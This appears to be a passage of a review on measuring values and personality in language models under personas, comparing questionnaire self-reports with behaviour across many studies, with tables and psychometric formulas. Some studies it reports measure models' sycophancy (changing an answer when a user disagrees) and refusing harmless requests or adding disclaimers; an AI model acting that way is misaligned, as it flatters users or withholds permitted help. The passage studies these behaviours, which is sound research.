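The cosines in the last column come in pairs with opposite signs (−.59 for men and +.62 for women, −.69 for the right and +.65 for the left). Song and colleagues read this as incoherence, but the average shifts in their appendix seem to support a different interpretation. In each of the four pairs, the two personas changed the replies in almost the same way. The cosine between the male and female shifts, for example, was +.92. Under all eight personas, the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction rose, and those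 for achievement, power, stimulation and tradition fell.

The alternating signs then follow from arithmetic. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the human shifts for two groups that together make up the whole sample, with sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$. Their weighted sum must be zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions:

$$h_B = -\frac{n_A}{n_B}\,h_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos(d, h_B) = -\cos(d, h_A)$$

where $d$ is any shift that both personas share. This holds for men and women, and approximately for the other pairs. A shared shift must therefore agree with one group about as much as it disagrees with the other, and the average comes out near zero. It must also match the human sign for about half the values. So the −.03 and the 40 out of 80 do not show that the replies moved at random. They are what a general effect of having any persona would produce.

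Such an effect could hide a real difference between two personas, such as the young and the old one. Comparing them with each other instead of with the baseline removes the effect. The table gives cosines calculated from the printed averages. The appendix scales each persona's reply shift to the same length, so the last column assumes that both personas in a pair moved the replies equally far.

| Pair | Shifts of the two personas, PVQ-40 | Shifts of the two personas, replies | Difference between personas vs human difference, PVQ-40 | Difference between personas vs human difference, replies |
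|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | +.11 | +.92 | +.66 | +.08 |
| Aged 20–39 and over 80 | −.83 | +.86 | +.95 | −.05 |
| Right-wing and left-wing | −.84 | +.93 | +.86 | −.62 |
| Below university and university | +.14 | +.89 | +.48 | −.09 |

The main finding holds after the shared effect is removed, as the questionnaire answers still track human differences and the replies still do not. The −.62 for politics deserves little weight because it could move towards zero if the left-wing persona had the larger effect.

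It is unclear what the shared effect is. A persona may make a model's replies a little kinder and more independent-minded. Or it may just make every ready-made reply less likely, because GPT-4o wrote them all in an assistant's voice. Suppose it makes every log-probability 5% more negative. A value scoring −160 drops to −168 and one scoring −200 drops to −210. After centring, the value that started higher has risen. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction did start highest on average across the seven models, and the shared shift closely resembles the starting profile (cosine about .80).

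Two controls would help to settle this. One is to use a persona with no content, such as "You are a person", followed by the same instruction to think, behave and talk accordingly. The other is to score replies by their average log-probability per token, which reduces the penalty for length. Song and colleagues reported this only for the comparison without personas, where the correlation between replies and PVQ-40 fell from .31 to −.04. The averages may also hide differences between models. Reply shifts had the same direction in at least six of the seven models in only 14 of the 80 cases, compared with 29 for PVQ-40.

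### How far the reply scores can be trusted

The human benchmark favours the questionnaires because it also comes from a questionnaire, the 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey. The study therefore compares people's questionnaire answers with models' questionnaire answers in one case and with models' replies to requests in the other. We don't know how people over 80 would reply to these requests. Han and colleagues recorded their raters' age and gender, so a researcher could at least test whether older and younger raters preferred different replies.

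Most of the human differences are also tiny. On benevolence, for example, right-wing respondents are 0.05 of a scale point below the whole sample. A model that imitated them perfectly would barely change its replies, and the change would be too small for a noisy measure to detect. Age is the best test because the differences are larger, up to half a point for conformity and stimulation. The questionnaires reproduced the human differences best for age, but the replies showed no sign of them.

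Another problem is that the fixed replies may be ones a model would hardly ever write. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every request, without a persona, and ranked these with the five ready-made replies by probability. Across all models, the best ready-made reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which is reassuring. For Gemma 3 27B, the median was 11, so the model typically gave all ten of its own replies a higher probability than any of the five. Its scores therefore compare replies it would hardly ever write. A persona probably makes this worse, and the options don't include what an 80-year-old character would write in its own words.

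These limits make the null result for replies less decisive than the contrast between +.60 and −.03 suggests. Even so, a developer who saw the PVQ-40 scores would conclude that the model had a good grasp of how old and young people differ, and nothing in the replies supports that conclusion.

When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o demographic personas and asked it to rate the replies, the ratings differed substantially between personas, but even these differences did not match those between human groups. The male persona scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than the female one, whereas women score 0.11 points higher than men in the European data. The left-wing persona scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism than the right-wing one, compared with a difference of 0.03 among people.

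### Personas that state a value

None of this is evidence about the officer prompt, which states that safety matters. Transfer is much greater in studies whose prompts state values explicitly.

When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to hold a value, its ratings of replies matching that value usually rose. They rose most for universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction. The rating for benevolence rose surprisingly little, by 0.11, compared with 1.08 for security.

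Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had models choose between actions instead of giving ratings. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values. They arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Four models answered every question under two instructions, one to pick the action that best reflects a given value and the other to answer as a person who strongly holds that value.

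The models recognised the right action 88.7% of the time but did slightly worse when role-playing the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this drop role-play resistance and treat it as a gap between knowing a value and acting on it.

The drop is real but small, and accuracy stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop may not reflect resistance, since someone who values achievement also has other commitments, such as a family and a mortgage, and may sensibly choose another action. Huang and colleagues report falls of up to 10% on the questions that a model had answered correctly when asked only to recognise the value. But because those questions were selected for correct answers, accuracy on them starts at 100%. It would fall even if the two instructions were equally hard, as long as the errors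 occurred on different questions.

Another part of the study tested ten models without personas. Their PVQ-40 profiles correlated at only .32 with their choices in the scenarios, compared with .41 for 47 human participants. With ten values, neither correlation differs reliably from zero or from the other. A weak link between questionnaire answers and choices is therefore not unique to language models.

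The newest evidence comes from free-text answers. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, situations in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, an upstream country plans a dam that would harm its neighbours, which sets power against universalism. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 6 for how well they fitted a value. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

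Each model answered neutrally, as a character on one side of the conflict, and as a character on the other. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the scores fell in the expected order. The two characters' scores differed by 2.46 points on average, from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern every decision. That value ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was hedonism, which GPT-5.2 otherwise ranked last.

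These shifts are large and appear in prose the models wrote, so stated values can reach beyond a questionnaire. But the prompts account for most of the effect. The character who favours the dam is "a national strategist focused on maximizing state power and resource control", and the model has to argue that character's case. The conflict is as easy to recognise as a PVQ item. A model that gives the implied answer whenever it can detect one would pass both this test and the one by Huang and colleagues.

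In the same study, models invited to speak well of power and conformity still gave slightly negative answers (−0.06 and −0.11 on a scale from −2 to +2), and models invited to criticise universalism remained favourable to it (+0.79). A persona may therefore change which side a model argues for more easily than how it evaluates the value itself, although the same automated judge scored both.

Song and colleagues found no human-like shift using demographic personas and a measure that doesn't reveal which values it tests, while Huang, Zhang and their colleagues found strong shifts using personas that name the value and tasks that make it visible. The four studies differ in both personas and measures, and either could explain the different results. An informative experiment would give a model the officer persona with and without "safety matters a great deal to you" and measure the probability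 of security replies in conversations that never bring up safety. Value Portrait could supply the requests, but only 14 of its 104 have a reply matched to security.

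## Self-descriptions compared with behaviour under a persona

Personality researchers have compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in more models and tasks than value researchers have, but their findings conflict. Two studies from one research group found that personas change how a model describes itself but have little consistent effect on what it does. Studies by two other groups found that self-descriptions and other outputs shift together. Nearly all of this work measures the Big Five personality traits, so it applies to value shifts only by analogy.

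### Personas that showed in questionnaires but not in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models one of two personas. (This is a different Han from the first author of *Value Portrait*.) One persona was agreeable, and the other was high in self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and stick to goals. Both prompts used keywords typical of the trait, in three styles from earlier research.

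The researchers paired each persona with one task. To test the agreeable persona for sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. With the self-regulated persona, the model played a card game that measures risk-taking, in which it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards won points and bad ones lost them.

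They then used logistic regression to see whether the scores revealed which runs had a persona.

| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficient, across three prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

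With a coefficient of 3.95, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{3.95}$, or about 52. With a coefficient of 0.03, each additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplies them by only 1.03.

The contrast is striking, but the test made behavioural effects hard to detect. Han and colleagues chose these two tasks because they had shown the most counterintuitive results without personas. They also fitted one slope for all 12 models, so if the agreeable persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the effects would cancel out. Sycophancy still significantly predicted the persona in at least one prompt style, so the behavioural effect is better described as unreliable than absent.

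### Shared and separate conversations

In a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) suspected that their earlier method had made a link between self-descriptions and behaviour hard to find. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour. The earlier study had also given the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model's answers were not in its context during the task.

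They therefore added a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, according to which people's intentions predict what they do. Each item is about a particular action in a particular situation. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while an intention item reads "in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

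The study covered 11 models and four tasks: sycophancy, the card game, honesty (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and implicit bias (how strongly a model pairs social groups with stereotyped words). The runs without personas differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt, and which of two policies the questionnaire described, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. A positive correlation means that the more strongly a model had endorsed a policy, the more it acted in line with it.

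| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +.47 | −.07 | +.09 |
| Honesty | +.67 | +.53 | +.38 |
| Card game | +.22 | +.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

These figures come from the behaviour-specific questionnaire. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most .07 on the first three tasks, even in a shared conversation.

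For sycophancy, the link between self-description and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Models described themselves similarly in both set-ups (a correlation of +.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). This makes sense, because a model that has just rated statements about deferring to others still has them in its prompt when the user disagrees with it, whereas in a separate conversation they cannot influence the task. The +.47 correlation is therefore mostly an effect of context. Asking the officer persona the security questions and then presenting the nephew's dilemma in the same conversation could inflate the correlation in the same way.

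The results for implicit bias were different. The pairings hardly changed between the two set-ups (+.98), probably because training had fixed them. Models produced more stereotyped pairings in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, so the correlation between self-reports and behaviour is negative. The honesty link mostly remained after separation, but Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two honesty policies are not opposites, which ruled out one of their checks.

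The last column comes from runs with 30 varied character descriptions. Personas made self-reports more stable between the two set-ups in 75% of the 44 combinations of model and task. But if a model's self-reports didn't predict its behaviour in separate conversations without personas, they didn't predict it with personas either. Two models' self-reports were already linked to their behaviour without personas, and adding personas weakened that link by .25 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and .15 in Llama 3.3 70B.

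This result supports only a narrow conclusion. The researchers chose the characters for their diversity, and a description of a geologist or a baker may not indicate how readily that character would defer to others or turn over cards. The model has to infer how the character would answer the questionnaire, and it may infer something different, or nothing at all, when it performs the task. The missing correlation shows that behaviour did not change in step with the self-reports, but the personas may still have changed behaviour.

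### Posts, choices and stories that matched the questionnaire

The main evidence that persona effects transfer from self-descriptions to behaviour comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal article 2025). They built personas from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and used qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set nine levels of each Big Five trait, for 45 settings in total. Combining these with 50 short biographies gave 2,250 profiles. Under each profile, four models, including GPT-4o, answered a 300-item questionnaire and separately wrote social media posts. A text-analysis tool estimated the personality expressed in the posts.

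Questionnaire scores and estimates from the posts correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The prompted level of a trait also correlated with the estimates from the posts, at .89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o.

The comparison with people flatters the models, because most people are near the middle of a trait and these prompts covered the whole range evenly. If the standard deviation of a trait grows by a factor $u$ and the relationship otherwise stays the same, a correlation $r$ becomes

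$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Doubling the spread would raise the human figure from .38 to .63, close to the models' .67.

The persona prompt is also a common cause of both measurements. Suppose the prompted level correlates at .90 with the questionnaire score and at .75 with the estimate from the posts. The two scores will then correlate at .90 × .75, or about .68, even if nothing else connects them. That correlation would be evidence of transfer, since the same instruction shaped two different outputs, but it wouldn't show that the questionnaire measured anything beyond the instruction.

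This study measures values only to check the personality questionnaire. Under the biographies alone, the conscientiousness scores of Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model, correlated at .74 with achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security on Schwartz's questionnaire. The directions of these correlations match findings in people, but the check compares two questionnaires and doesn't measure behaviour.

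In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied value conflicts) measured personality in three ways. Four models played 75 famous people and fictional characters, and 200 users whose personas came from real chatbot conversations. Each persona rated itself on 18 questionnaire items, chose between actions in 30 scenarios, and answered 18 open questions. The choices had a fixed scoring key, and a language model scored the open answers. All three methods measured the same six facets (narrower parts) of the Big Five, including respectfulness and creative imagination.

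For each persona, the researchers correlated the six self-reported scores with the six scores from the choices or the open answers. The table shows the averages for the 75 well-known personas.

| What the prompt contained | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Quotations from the person, with the name removed | .74 |
| A description written from those quotations | .81 |
| Encyclopedia passages, with the name removed | .81 |
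| The name only | .85 |
| The name and the person's traits | .92 |

These figures are high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Each correlation rests on only six points. If nearly every persona scores high on respectfulness and low on emotional volatility, each self-report will correlate well with the other personas' choices as well as its own persona's. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by trying to match each persona's behaviour to the right self-report out of 75. The best match was correct for 15% of personas using scenario choices and 10% using open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance. The self-reports do carry information specific to each persona, but much less than a correlation of .92 suggests.

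Correlating one facet at a time across personas avoids the problem of a shared profile. For the well-known personas, self-reports correlated at .80 with the scenario choices and .71 with the open answers.

A model can also play a consistent character who is quite unlike the person described. Self-reports correlated at .95 with personality ratings by an online community when the prompt stated those ratings, but at only about .30 when the model had to infer the traits from quotations.

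### The multitrait-multimethod test

High correlations between methods could also arise if a model gave every persona a generally favourable or unfavourable profile. Respectfulness in the questionnaire would then correlate with curiosity, productiveness and other desirable traits, as well as with respectfulness in the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with the multitrait-multimethod approach, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. It measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations.

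Suppose self-reported respectfulness correlates at .80 with respectfulness in the scenarios. The test asks whether this figure is

- significantly above zero;
- higher than correlations between different traits measured by different methods, such as self-reported respectfulness and curiosity in the scenarios;
- higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as self-reported respectfulness and self-reported curiosity.

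The last requirement is usually the hardest to meet, because two scores from one questionnaire share its response biases. If self-reported respectfulness and curiosity correlated at .85, the .80 correlation would not meet the requirement, because sharing a method would produce a stronger correlation than sharing a trait.

For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tests, one for each combination of facet, pair of methods, model and type of persona description. The correlation was above zero in 99% of the tests, passed the comparison across methods in 79%, passed the comparison within a method in 71%, and met all three requirements in 68%. For the personas from two collections of chatbot conversations, it met all three in 75% and 63% of tests.

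The failures were concentrated in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the last requirement in only 18% of its tests on the well-known personas. An average pass rate is therefore a poor guide to any one trait, and a researcher interested in security would need the result for security. Security should correlate with conformity and tradition, its neighbours in Schwartz's circle, so comparing it with stimulation or self-direction would be a fairer test of whether a model distinguishes between values.

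The test rules out a general halo effect from the persona, but a model that complies only superficially could still pass it, as it could an invariance test, if it recognises which trait each scenario is about.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how directly their personas state the trait. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agreement was highest when the prompt named the traits. Serapio-García and colleagues also named the traits in their personas and specified their intensity. Kocielnik and colleagues used varied characters that usually left the model to infer how to act. But this difference cannot fully explain the results, because the agreeable and self-regulated personas of Han and colleagues also stated their traits.

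The wording may need to name an action that the task allows. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, put ten personas with different learning styles into three investigation games. The games offered the same kinds of action but told different stories, about a disease, a computer fault and a theft. A classifier that had learned to recognise personas in one story identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. The most consistent persona was one that "prefers learning through conversation", which corresponds directly to the game's option to talk. When Wang and colleagues replaced such words in a persona that had carried over well, while keeping its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. (The story itself influenced the agents' information-gathering far more than the persona did.)

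By that account, "agreeable" is a poor instruction for a moral dilemma because it doesn't specify whether an agreeable person should change their mind. Likewise, "safety matters a great deal to you" might transfer well to a choice between two locks but poorly to the nephew's decision about the boat.

The studies also use different kinds of behaviour. A social media post is a natural place to talk about oneself, and when Serapio-García and colleagues prompted Flan-PaLM 540B for extreme neuroticism, the most frequent words in its posts included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous". Zhang and colleagues asked personas open questions about things they had done, so the answers only described behaviour. Their scenarios required choices, but each list of options ran from low to high on one trait, much like a questionnaire scale. Turning over cards has no such connection with describing a character.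 Models may be better at sustaining a persona when writing about it than when making decisions under it.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) falls between these extremes. The study used 11 short decision tasks and kept only those in which human decisions correlated with the intended trait, with correlations between .21 and .54. Each task required a number, such as how many points to allocate, and then a brief reason. Fourteen models took on personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on a five-point trait scale. In 12 of the 14, behaviour was further from the target than self-reports were, although for some the difference was tiny.

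Their figures also show that behaviour did respond to the personas. A model that ignored its persona and always scored $d$, somewhere between 2 and 4, would miss the two targets by an average of

$$\frac{(4-d)+(d-2)}{2} = 1$$

Averaged over the 14 models, the actual miss was 0.59 for behaviour and 0.44 for self-reports. This looks more like partial transfer than a complete separation between words and actions. However, the score covers both the number and the written reason, so a model could get some of it by explaining an ordinary decision in the persona's voice.

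A language model scored those answers, and one also scored the open answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Such judges may share biases with the models they score. Yang and colleagues had four people rate 200 responses and found that 98.5% of the judge's scores were within one point of the median human rating. Zhang and colleagues compared three automated judges and found little difference, but all three could share a bias. The scenario choices in their study needed no judge and agreed with the self-reports even better than the open answers did, so judge bias cannot account for the main result.

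*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested models without personas, using items about things models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The objection that the Big Five may not describe models well therefore doesn't apply. The questionnaire was highly reliable, with alphas of at least .93, but its scores correlated at only .09 on average with how people rated the models' replies. For responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), self-reports correlated at .53 with automated judges' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings. With only 25 models, the difference between those correlations was barely significant (p = .04), but it is still a good reason to have people rate some of the text in any persona study.

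In the same study, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on scenario questions (an average correlation of −.07). Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement between similar formats, but their prompts contained personas, which gave the model a common source for its answers in every format. The two results are compatible if the persona produces the consistency and the default model has little of its own.

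Another reason for weak results is that one act is a noisy measure of any broad trait. Suppose a trait correlates at $r$ with each of $k$ different acts, and the acts correlate at $c$ with one another. The trait's correlation with their average is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $r$ = .20 and $c$ = .10, this rises from .20 for one act to .53 for the average of 20. The acts have to differ, because averaging 20 runs of the same card game reduces random noise but keeps whatever is peculiar to card games. Han and colleagues used one task per persona, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues scored many posts and Zhang and colleagues averaged five scenarios for each facet. This difference alone may explain some of the disagreement. It doesn't explain the sycophancy result of Kocielnik and colleagues, because that link disappeared once the conversations were separate, even though the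 task and questionnaire stayed the same.

### Traits that change behaviour differently from people's

A persona can change a model's behaviour without making it behave like a person with the same trait. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 human dialogues with simulated ones in which two copies of a model argued over an online purchase. The buyer and seller could settle on a refund, the removal of bad reviews, or an apology. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Big Five personas drawn from the range of personalities among the human participants.

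More agreeable personas ended with lower scores in all three models, while no trait significantly predicted people's scores. In people, neuroticism mattered more for whether they accepted an offer, and none of the models reproduced that. Extraverted people made more competitive moves, and so did extraverted personas in GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

Agreeable personas escalated the dispute less often in GPT-4o mini and Claude, and reciprocated cooperation more often in GPT-4o mini and Gemini. This behaviour fits the meaning of "agreeable", so it is evidence of transfer even where it differs from the human data. The models may be expressing a purer version of the trait than real people have, much as they exaggerated the correlations between scales in the study of Taiwanese students.

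The effect of agreeableness on scores is harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues made the apology more important to agreeable personas, following a pattern in the human data, and calculated each score from what the negotiator considered important. Agreeableness could therefore affect scores through the formula as well as the negotiation. Finding a significant effect in the models but not in people also doesn't prove that the effects differ, especially when an explicit prompt varies the trait in the models and a questionnaire measures it in people.

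A company that wants a patient tutor may accept a persona that is more consistently patient than a real person. That consistency is a bigger problem for someone who uses simulated people to predict how a real dispute will end, because it could make the forecast consistently wrong.

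## Stability across scenarios, conversations and deployments

One persona can be more cautious than another on average but less cautious in a particular conversation. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, shows how often to expect this by dividing the variation in answers among its sources.

### Variance components

Suppose many personas, including the retired police officer and a florist, answer many security items, each in several framings. A framing is the context in which the model receives the item, such as a questionnaire, a chat about chess or a request for a news article. The table divides the differences between the personas' answers into four parts. The sizes of these parts are invented.

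| Source | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.30 | The officer scores higher than the florist overall |
| Persona-by-item | 0.20 | The officer's lead is large on door locks and small on border controls |
| Persona-by-framing | 0.25 | The officer's lead is large in a questionnaire and small in a chat |
| Residual | 0.25 | Other combinations, and chance differences between runs |

These parts are called variance components. The example omits differences that affect every persona alike, such as an item that everyone endorses, because they cancel out when the personas answer the same questions.

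Averaging over items and framings shrinks every component except the persona's own. With $n_i$ items, each asked in $n_f$ framings, the dependability of a persona's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pf}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_i n_f}}$$

where the four variances follow the order of the table. One item in one framing gives 0.30. Ten items crossed with five framings give 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.005) = 0.80.

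Adding items alone helps much less. Ten items in a single framing give 0.50, and a hundred give only 0.54, because all the answers share whatever is peculiar to that framing. Value questionnaires usually use many items and one framing.

A dependability of 0.80 also applies only to the average of those 50 answers. That average correlates at 0.30/√0.375 = 0.49 with the persona's answer to a new item in a new framing, so it explains about 24% of the variation in such answers. A developer could be right that the officer persona is more cautious than the florist and still often be wrong about the officer's advice on a particular holiday plan.

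### Why personas explained 92% of the variation in one study and 4% in another

Two studies of personas seem to contradict each other about the size of the persona component. Neither measured values.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either no persona or one with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In nearly 3,500 separate conversations, the model described a working day and then filled in a 12-item symptom scale, scored from 0 to 36. The persona explained 92.3% of the variation in these self-reports. Three language models that had not seen the persona prompt rated the descriptions on a matching scale, and the persona explained 89.5% of the variation in their ratings.

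In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave police-officer personas situational-judgment tests and found that the persona explained only 3.75% of the variation in choices. The scenario explained 38.93%, and the remaining 57.32% was unexplained. In these tests, the respondent reads about a predicament and picks one of several actions. In one scenario, an officer arrives alone at a closed shop, finds the door pried open and must decide whether to wait for backup. Each of the six options represents a trait from HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five with honesty-humility added. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

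The range of personas accounts for part of the gap. The average self-report rose from 1.2 for the low-ADHD persona to 29.0 for the high one, most of the scale. Yost and colleagues used personas that differed in age, background and temperament, but all were police officers. A narrower range would have lowered the ADHD figure too. Based on the printed averages and standard deviations, the persona would have explained about 71% of the variation if the study had compared only the moderate and high personas, and about 17% if it had compared only the moderate persona with no persona.

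The studies also analysed different quantities. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues analysed totals over 12 items about one condition, always in the same framing. Such a design can't separate the persona component from the persona-by-framing component, and it averages away most of the noise. The invented shares above show how much this matters. If the residual consists entirely of chance differences between runs, a study of this design would report a persona share of

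$$\frac{0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20/12}{0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20/12 + 0.25/12} = 0.96$$

although the persona accounts for only 0.30 of the variation in single answers.

Yost and colleagues analysed single choices in very different scenarios without including a term for the persona-by-scenario interaction, so that interaction was counted as unexplained variance. They call 3.75% a lower bound for this reason. The six options also have no natural order. The total variance of 2.40 suggests that they were numbered from 1 to 6, and if so, a different numbering would give somewhat different variance shares.

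Their trait scores were still highly repeatable, with correlations of .87 to .99 between repeated runs. This is compatible with the small persona share because each trait score combines answers to many scenarios. Given their variance shares, an average over about 95 scenarios would have a dependability of .86.

### How real people's answers divide

People's survey answers also have a large person-by-item component, so a large persona-by-item component doesn't necessarily indicate item artifacts. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used data from about 2,000 people who answered the same survey questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The questions covered many topics, including economic preferences and policy. After subtracting the average human answer to each question, they divided the remaining differences as follows.

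| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Person (answering higher or lower than others in general) | 6.4% |
| Person-by-question (a lasting difference on a particular question) | 54.8% |
| Noise (whatever changed between the two occasions) | 38.8% |

Separating a lasting peculiarity from noise requires asking the questions at least twice. The person share is small partly because the questions have little in common, so a questionnaire about one value should give a larger share.

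Ahn and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1-mini predicted the same people's answers from personas built from their other survey records. It recovered about a third of the person component but only a tenth of the person-by-question component. Predicting from people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-question component, so much of it is predictable in principle. Giving everyone the average human answer was more accurate overall than using the model (75.6 against 72.7 on a 100-point scale).

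Longer persona descriptions helped only a little. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.1% of the variation between people in another dataset. This rose to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full set of survey records. Training on people's answers brought the spread of predictions in that dataset closer to the human spread, but the predictions matched individual people less well. The model did much better where the persona was relevant to the question. The person-by-question differences it recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions.

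This analysis measures how well a model matches particular people, so it doesn't show how the model's own answers divide. It does provide a standard for simulated respondents. A persona that raised every security item by the same amount would have a very reliable score but would be unlike most people, who care about some kinds of safety more than others.

### Value scores after conversations on unrelated topics

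In an early study, *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether personas' values persist when the framing changes. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Each model first exchanged a few messages in character about grammar, history, chess, a joke or a poem. It then answered the 40-item PVQ, with each item asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

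The study measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is high if Gandalf, for instance, outranks the same characters on benevolence whatever the topic. Within-profile stability is high if Gandalf ranks the ten values in the same order whatever the topic.

Rank-order stability was low. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest correlations between topics, at .43 for the Tolkien characters and .50 for the real people. Many models scored far lower. Kovač and colleagues compare these figures with correlations of .57 for children over two years and .66 for young adults over eight years, although for the models only the topic of a short chat changed.

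A correlation of .43 means that 43% of the variation between characters persisted from one topic to another. If all pairs of topics correlate equally, averaging over five topics would raise this share to 5 × .43/(1 + 4 × .43) = .79. The same model could therefore look unreliable to a user who talks to a character once but fairly reliable to a researcher who averages over several conversations. Some of the instability may also be noise, since scores would probably differ even between two chats on the same topic.

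Longer conversations reduced the differences between characters. Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from .42 after three messages to about .16 after 43, while its within-profile stability stayed high. The characters had drifted towards similar priorities. If every character eventually puts benevolence first and power last, each profile can be stable even though the personas no longer differ. High within-profile stability is therefore weak evidence that a persona prompt still has an effect.

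Some choices were more stable than the value scores. Kovač and colleagues asked the real-world personas how much time they would spend on religious practice, and the best models reached rank-order correlations of about .67. The highest correlation was .31 for giving coins to beggars of different fictional races and .16 for returning a lost bag. A famous person's religion is often well documented, but the model has to infer whether a fictional character such as an elf would return a lost bag.

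All these models are now old, and newer ones may maintain a persona more consistently. Tests of stability still need several topics and several personas, because testing one persona after one chat would have missed both the reordering and the drift.

### Self-reports hold steady while observer ratings fall

The ADHD study also followed personas through 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports changed by at most 0.2 points out of 36, while observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-ADHD persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The fall for the high-ADHD persona varied considerably by model, with 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

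The self-reports are easier to keep stable because the persona prompt stays in the context and the questionnaire items directly cover the symptoms that the prompt describes. The observers can rate only what comes up in the conversation.

The same group (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) investigated the decline further in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. Five models played students with the same three levels of ADHD in conversations of nine exchanges. In one condition, another model asked open questions about the school day. In the other, the questions followed a fixed script on lectures, group work and homework, with two follow-up questions on each. The persona completed the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation.

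| Change from first to last rating, education setting | Open conversation | Scripted conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High-ADHD persona, self-report | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| High-ADHD persona, observers | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate-ADHD persona, self-report | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Moderate-ADHD persona, observers | −2.8 | −0.1 |

The script removed about 97% of the decline for the high persona. A workplace version gave the same general pattern.

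Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the open conversations may have moved away from situations in which attention problems would show. The scripted results favour this explanation, since a persona that had faded by the ninth exchange should have shown fewer attention problems in the scripted conversations too. But the script may also have kept the persona active by repeatedly raising relevant situations. A test would be to let an open conversation run for eight exchanges and then ask the scripted question about homework. If the attention problems appeared at full strength in the answer, that would mean the persona had not faded and the open conversation had only lacked situations that would reveal them.

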